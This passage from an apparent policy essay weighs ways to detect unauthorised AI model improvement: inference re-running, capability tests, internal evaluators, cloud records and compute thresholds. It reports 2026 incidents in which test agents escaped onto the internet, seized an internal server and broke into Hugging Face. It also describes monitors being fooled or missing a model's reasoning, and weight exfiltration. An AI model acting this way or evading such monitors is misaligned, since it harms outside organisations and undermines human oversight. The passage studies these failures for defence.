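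The headline results in *DiFR* concern compressed weights, sampling errors and software bugs, so how well the method would detect a small fine-tune has to be estimated. Akgül and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed a model's most likely next token at 1–4% of positions. Suppose honest answers mismatch at 2% of positions, a fine-tune adds 1 to 4 percentage points, and tokens are independent. A verifier who only counts mismatches would then need between 320 and 3,700 tokens, at most a few pages of text, to catch the fine-tune 95% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate. A deliberate cheat could make detection harder. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which describes another way to verify inference, considers attackers who tamper with a model while keeping the activity of its last layer, which some checks examine, nearly unchanged.

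Getting the right answers into the sample is a bigger problem. A company could serve customers with the declared model and use the fine-tuned one for its own research. If a share q of the declared answers comes from altered weights, the chance that n random checks include at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.1%, the verifier needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of sampling at least one real case. Re-running them takes less than two H100-hours if each has 1,000 tokens and the model has 100 billion active parameters. But with a 1% false-alarm rate per answer, the verifier would get about 30 false alarms and three real cases, and would have to follow up each with a longer sample. The sample doesn't include answers that the company never declared, and finding those takes something like the current probe that Kimpson tested.

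Re-running can still help an auditor who is looking for scaffold searches because it makes the logs harder to fake, though somebody then has to read the transcripts. To show the auditor a harmless transcript, a company would have to generate it with the declared model, on chips it also has to account for.

The same check could slow down an AI system or a thief trying to smuggle weights out through a server's ordinary answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimate that it would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate below 1% and its introduction puts it at 0.01%, a hundredfold difference that matters a lot to a company producing millions of answers. The scheme also assumes that the fault lies in the serving software, so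 it offers no protection against a model that gives away its own weights while the software runs correctly. Nor can it check a stolen copy running elsewhere, because nobody declares that copy's outputs for re-running.

### Repeated capability tests

A capability test measures the result of an improvement instead of the work behind it, so it can detect gains from any route. The tester needs access to internal models, since a company may use a model for research long before releasing it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the US government learn to measure frontier capabilities itself, ideally with an index that includes private benchmarks, which are harder to game. It also suggests letting outside organisations test internal models.

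A test of the model alone would miss a better scaffold. The tester could run every test in both a fixed reference scaffold and the developer's best one, with the same token budget each time. If both scores rise, the weights have probably changed, but if only the score in the developer's scaffold rises, the change is probably in the scaffold.

Small tests can't detect small gains. With n new tasks each time and a success rate near p, the smallest difference that stands out from chance is about

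1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

At a 60% success rate, this is 18 percentage points for 60 tasks and 4 points for 1,000. Running 1,000 tasks at 500,000 tokens each on a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 280 H100-hours, or $560 at $2 an hour. A monthly test is therefore cheap for any government. Writing enough new tasks would cost much more, and METR has reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

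Capability tests are a poor defence against an unauthorised system. A copy running on stolen chips won't be tested, and a system still inside the company could deliberately answer badly. A state could refuse the tests or submit an older model. O'Gara and colleagues describe hardware that might let outsiders evaluate a model without direct access to its weights. That would remove one reason for refusing, but the tester would still have to know that the model submitted was the state's best.

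### Research speed and evaluators inside companies

A capability test can't reveal new training methods until the next model is ready. Earlier evidence has to come from inside the company: how quickly experiments succeed, how much of the work AI does, and whether gains hold up at larger scale. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the fullest public attempt to collect this evidence.

Companies may guard this information more closely than information about safety. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, no company had withheld from publication anything important to the report's conclusions. Anthropic redacted far more from the later study of research speed.

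An evaluator working inside a company can check claims by experiment. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks at Anthropic with access to internal systems, acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. An outsider probably could not have learned either fact from a published safety report.

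All of this depends on an invitation from the company, which can narrow it, as Anthropic did when it dropped one of METR's planned checks. An inspector in a state bound by a training limit would need the right to interview researchers, which is much more intrusive than the right to clamp a meter onto a cable.

### Records held by cloud and model providers

Cloud companies could run identity checks like those banks do. Ansari describes checks that would establish who owns the customer, who its key staff are and what it wants the chips for. The companies could also issue a warning when a customer's total chip-hours reach a set fraction of a legal threshold. A warning at 1% of 10²⁵ FLOP would come after about 69,000 H100-hours, so neither the 3-hour fine-tune nor the 56-hour agent search would trigger one. Customers can also stay below the warning level by splitting their work between companies.

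When an AI system is acting without authorisation, identity checks are more promising than chip-hour counts, because the system has to pass a check or take over someone else's account before it can rent its first server.

A company that hosts models has the text of each request, at least while it keeps its logs. It could look for accounts that repeatedly send an agent's source code and a record of its failures and ask for a better version. Thousands of ordinary software developers do that, so the pattern is weak evidence by itself. It would be much more suspicious on an account normally used to translate invoices.

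### How people noticed unauthorised agents in 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests reached the internet and attacked real organisations. Although the agents were trying to solve their tests rather than improve themselves, these cases are the best record so far of how people notice unauthorised AI activity.

The largest one began inside OpenAI. In its technical report, OpenAI says that agents took control of an internal software package server on 26 June. The next day, a security tool reported a scan of the research network. On-call staff traced the scan to a test in which agents were using the server as a message board, and decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. Responders then found the break-in, closed that route and let testing resume on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

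Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a language model that sorts through its security logs. OpenAI got its own alert on 19 July, triggered by unusual requests involving access rights, but didn't connect it to the break-in until 20 July. It asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

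Anthropic had no alarm. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that staff searched 141,006 stored test runs after reading OpenAI's disclosure, and within two days found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two victims they managed to reach hadn't noticed. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which was found in August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

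On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spotted unusual data transfers out of its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. The activity had started on 25 July, according to a passage from the institute's technical paper quoted by Willison (2026).

| Case | Signal | Who noticed | Time since the activity began |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Scan of the research network | OpenAI's on-call staff | 1 day, but the test continued |
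| OpenAI, July | Unusual requests involving access rights | OpenAI's security responders | 11 days |
| The same attack at Hugging Face | AI sorting of security logs | Hugging Face | At most 5 days |
| Anthropic, from April | Search of stored transcripts | Anthropic | Up to 3 months |
| Anthropic, January | Later search of stored transcripts | Anthropic | About 7 months |
| AISI, July | Unusual outgoing data | AISI's security team | About 3 days |

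None of these alarms came from chip use. The agents were running on chips set aside for approved tests, so an owner looking for chips without an approved user would have found nothing wrong. In the unauthorised case, a system might be detected simply because it is running. That applies to a system on stolen chips, but not to one that misuses a job it has permission to run.

Most of the live signals came from the agents interacting with something outside their own task, such as a network, an access system or another company's servers. A system quietly rewriting its own scaffold would have fewer such interactions.

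People also had trouble understanding what they saw. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board. The board gave many agents a shared, lasting memory, which makes it a crude scaffold improvement, but in early July the leaders responsible for detection still didn't know how significant it was. Automated monitors can fail in a similar way. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the incident that most worried the company, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet it was attacking as a simulation.

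### What legal thresholds count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The small fine-tune from the first section used 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and would have to be about 800,000 times larger to reach it.

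California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, counting compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting one large training programme into stages. But it would take about 24 million of the small fine-tunes to reach it.

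Proposed international limits are much lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the treaty would also require runs above 10²² FLOP to be declared and approved, and would separately ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

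| Rule | Threshold | The fine-tune as a share of it | Scaffold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP of training | 1/2,400,000 | Not counted |
| EU, modified model | A third of the original training, here 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/800,000 | Not counted |
| California | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later changes | 1/24,000,000 | Probably not counted |
| Draft treaty, post-training ban | 10²³ FLOP | 1/24,000 | Not counted |
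| Draft treaty, approval needed | 10²² FLOP | 1/2,400 | Not counted |

Lawmakers had good reason to leave out small changes, since a threshold low enough to include a 3 H100-hour job would cover students and hobbyists. Counting inference as well wouldn't help much, because the agent search takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, still 500 times below the lowest threshold in the table. Even the existing thresholds rely on companies to report their compute honestly. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check the figures.

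The draft treaty tries to close this gap by also banning research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, which could in principle include scaffold research. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty's combined measures would work if governments adopted them today, but concede that new development methods could weaken them. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt has to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, because progress in one can offset limits on another. Inspectors enforcing the research ban would need interviews, logs and transcripts far more than data on power use.

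### Limiting research compute

Because experiments need chips, a cap on R&D compute slows the search for better methods whatever researchers are looking for, so no one has to judge each experiment. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a forum post, argues for a hard limit on the total compute that AI companies use for internal research. It rejects taxes on tokens, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training as unattractive on their own.

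That breadth is also its main drawback, because the same budget covers experiments that make models cheaper to run, more reliable or more useful to doctors. Exempting safety research would help, but an auditor would again have to sort jobs by purpose, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe their work as safety research. IFP, a think tank, supports some preparation for slowing AI down but warns against taking such a decision lightly, given the benefits of more advanced AI.

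A cap would also slow some routes much more than others. In the example from the previous section, the company would have to cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 15%, a reduction of about three-quarters. It would probably start with near-frontier trials, which take most of the compute in a search for new training methods. The small trials take very little compute, so all of them could continue. For a fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents, 15% is 255,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 4,500 agent searches an hour. Restricting which models may do research would affect scaffold work more directly. AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, which is a long version of the waiting period. An auditor would again need the job logs to check compliance.
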